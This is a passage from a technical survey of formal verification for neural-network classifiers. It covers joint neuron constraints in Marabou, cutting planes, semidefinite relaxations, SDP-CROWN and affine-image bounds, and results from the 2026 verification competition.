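where each $e_k$ is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ and $s_k$ is the slope of the neuron's upper or lower line. At least two of the $e_k$ must be nonzero. This leaves $3^d - 2d - 1$ choices of signs, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method bounds the left-hand side in each combination of neuron states and uses the weakest bound as $t$, so the constraint remains valid even if some of the combinations are impossible.

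In their worked example, eight constraints on one pair of neurons raise the lower bound from $-0.15$ to $0.1$. Twelve constraints covering all the unstable neurons give the same bound.

They added the method to Marabou, which then splits neurons as usual, and gave it almost four hours per query. The networks classify digits, and several use leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs instead of being flat. The last three columns count the queries that Marabou settled with each method for its initial bounds:

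| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Joint constraints, selected neurons | Joint constraints, nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| All six networks | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Selecting a few neurons usually works much better than constraining nearly all of them. The third row is an exception, where the full set of constraints settled every query, taking 6,485 seconds on average.

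The joint constraints may not account for all of the improvement over DeepPoly, because the new method also solves linear programs to tighten all the neurons' bounds, which the DeepPoly version doesn't do at this stage. A test with the linear programs but without the joint constraints would separate the two effects. The range of inputs is also narrow, since 144 of the 344 queries concern the same handwritten digit.

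### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every real solution satisfies but that excludes some points of the relaxation. In the original small network, $h_1 - h_2 \le 0.5$ is a cut. It is valid because the two pre-activations differ by $0.5$, and ReLU never increases the difference between two values. The spurious point has $h_1 = 0.75$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the cut removes it.

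The margin equals $c - (h_1 - h_2) + h_2$. With the cut, this is at least $c - 0.5$, the exact minimum. The cut also holds for inputs of any size, so with $c = 0.6$ the linear program now certifies every radius, not only those below 0.7.

GCP-CROWN takes the cuts that a mixed-integer solver routinely generates and gives each one a multiplier in the backward pass, so a graphics processor can use them without solving the linear program.

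BICCOS derives its cuts from branch and bound. Suppose the search has ruled out the case where the first neuron is off and the second is on. The cut $\delta_2 \le \delta_1$ on the binary variables excludes this combination from every other branch. This cut doesn't remove the spurious point, which is compatible with $\delta_1 = 0.75$ and $\delta_2 = 0$, but in a large search it can keep the verifier from examining the same combination again. NeuralSAT uses a similar idea from logic solvers, which add a new rule for each contradiction they find.

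Chiu and colleagues ran BICCOS and β-CROWN on 14 networks with $\ell_2$ perturbations. BICCOS certified at most 1.5 percentage points more images than β-CROWN on any network. These methods work with boxes, which fit $\ell_2$ regions badly, so this small gain is weak evidence of how much cuts help with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Instead of adding linear constraints one at a time, a verifier can use quadratic ones. In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026), the starting point is an exact description of ReLU:

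$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h(h - z) = 0.$$

The product forces $h$ to be either 0 or $z$. Quadratic equations are as hard to solve as the original problem, so a semidefinite relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable. It arranges the new variables in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, which means no combination of the original variables can have a negative square. The resulting problem is convex and retains some information about how neurons vary together.

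The network with margin $2.5 - h_1 - h_2$ shows how this helps. Since $h^2 = hz$,

$$(2h - z)^2 = 4h^2 - 4hz + z^2 = z^2.$$

Let $u_i = 2h_i - z_i$ for each neuron. Because $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$,

$$u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 \le 4.$$

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most $\sqrt8$. Hence

$$h_1 + h_2 = x_1 + \tfrac12(u_1 + u_2) \le 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41.$$

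The margin is at least $0.09$, so the network is robust. The argument never asks which neurons are on.

The method works even better when the input region is a disc of radius 1. Then $2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$ is at most 2, and the same steps give the exact limit:

| Input region | True maximum of $h_1 + h_2$ | Triangles | Quadratic argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of radius 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.41 |
| Disc of radius 1 | 2 | 2.41 | 2 |

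The drawback is the size of the matrix, which would have about 14 million entries for the digit classifier with 784 inputs and six layers of 500 neurons. Chiu and colleagues consider full semidefinite relaxations infeasible for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, even with recent solvers. These relaxations are also too slow to compute the pre-activation bounds of every neuron.

Azuma and colleagues prove that a relaxation using small matrix blocks instead of one large matrix is exact for certain networks with one hidden layer. Each unstable neuron may share inputs with at most one other unstable neuron, and the shared inputs must affect both neurons through a single common quantity. Each neuron's remaining inputs must be able to turn it on or off whatever values the shared inputs take. The result also requires a condition on the objective.

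Neither small example here meets the theorem's conditions, because the neurons in the first network have no inputs of their own and those in the second share two independent inputs. In a fully connected image classifier, nearly every first-layer neuron uses the same pixels, so the theorem is more useful for understanding when the relaxation is exact than for verifying such classifiers.

### Semidefinite bounds inside the backward pass

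SDP-CROWN (2025) brings part of this precision to larger networks with $\ell_2$ perturbations. For each layer, it encloses the possible pre-activations in both a box and an axis-aligned ellipsoid. A semidefinite relaxation over this region gives a simple formula for valid linear bounds, so the backward pass can use them without a semidefinite solver.

The next weight matrix usually rotates the ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN then has to enclose it in a new ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, which can be much too wide in some directions. Affine-image propagation, the method of Chiu and colleagues, keeps the rotated shape. Using that shape exactly would require a large semidefinite constraint at every step, so they replace the constraint with a stricter condition that needs only sums of matrix entries. The resulting bounds are still valid but slightly looser.

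The table gives the percentage of images that each method certified. The last column is the percentage on which a PGD attack failed, which no sound verifier can exceed:

| Network and $\ell_2$ radius | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splits | PGD failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training, 0.15 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| Digits, adversarial training, 0.25 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
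| Photographs, adversarial training, 32/255 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| Photographs, Lipschitz-limited training, 24/255 | 3 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 58 | 59.5 |

In the second row, a better enclosure certifies 90.5% of the images without splitting, while β-CROWN certifies 2.5% with up to 150 seconds of splitting. Combining a better enclosure with splitting works better than either alone. On the adversarially trained photograph classifier, the affine-image method took about 25 seconds per image and SDP-CROWN took 8 seconds.

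### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition's regular track had 3,373 cases from 24 benchmarks. Each case had its own time limit, and the limits within most benchmarks added up to no more than six hours. α,β-CROWN, the winner, combines adjustable slopes, neuron splits and cuts. It settled 3,164 cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on four of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

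| Benchmark | Networks | Time per case | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 116 s | 100% |
| Digits and small photographs | 7 layers of 250 neurons | about 30 s | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 80.0% |
| Hard cases after certified training | 7-layer convolutional | about 360 s | 63.3% |

Reluplex sometimes needed hours or days for the collision-avoidance networks. The largest image classifier in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but some of its 18 cases allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

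These percentages come from inputs selected for difficulty, so they don't measure how many ordinary images a verifier can certify. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. The hard cases after certified training came from a larger test of 60,000 image-network pairs. α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on only 5% of those pairs, though the figure was 14% for one of the six networks.

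SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of what splits and cuts contribute. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. On the collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139. The totals for the whole track were 544 and 1,982, but they exaggerate the difference because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in only 17 benchmarks.

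Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs now mostly play a supporting role. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN uses Gurobi to solve a mixed-integer program with pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN. Vibecheck, which placed second, also includes a mixed-integer solver, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, solves linear programs with Gurobi. The tools n2v and nnenum, which rely more heavily on linear programs, placed eighth and eleventh.
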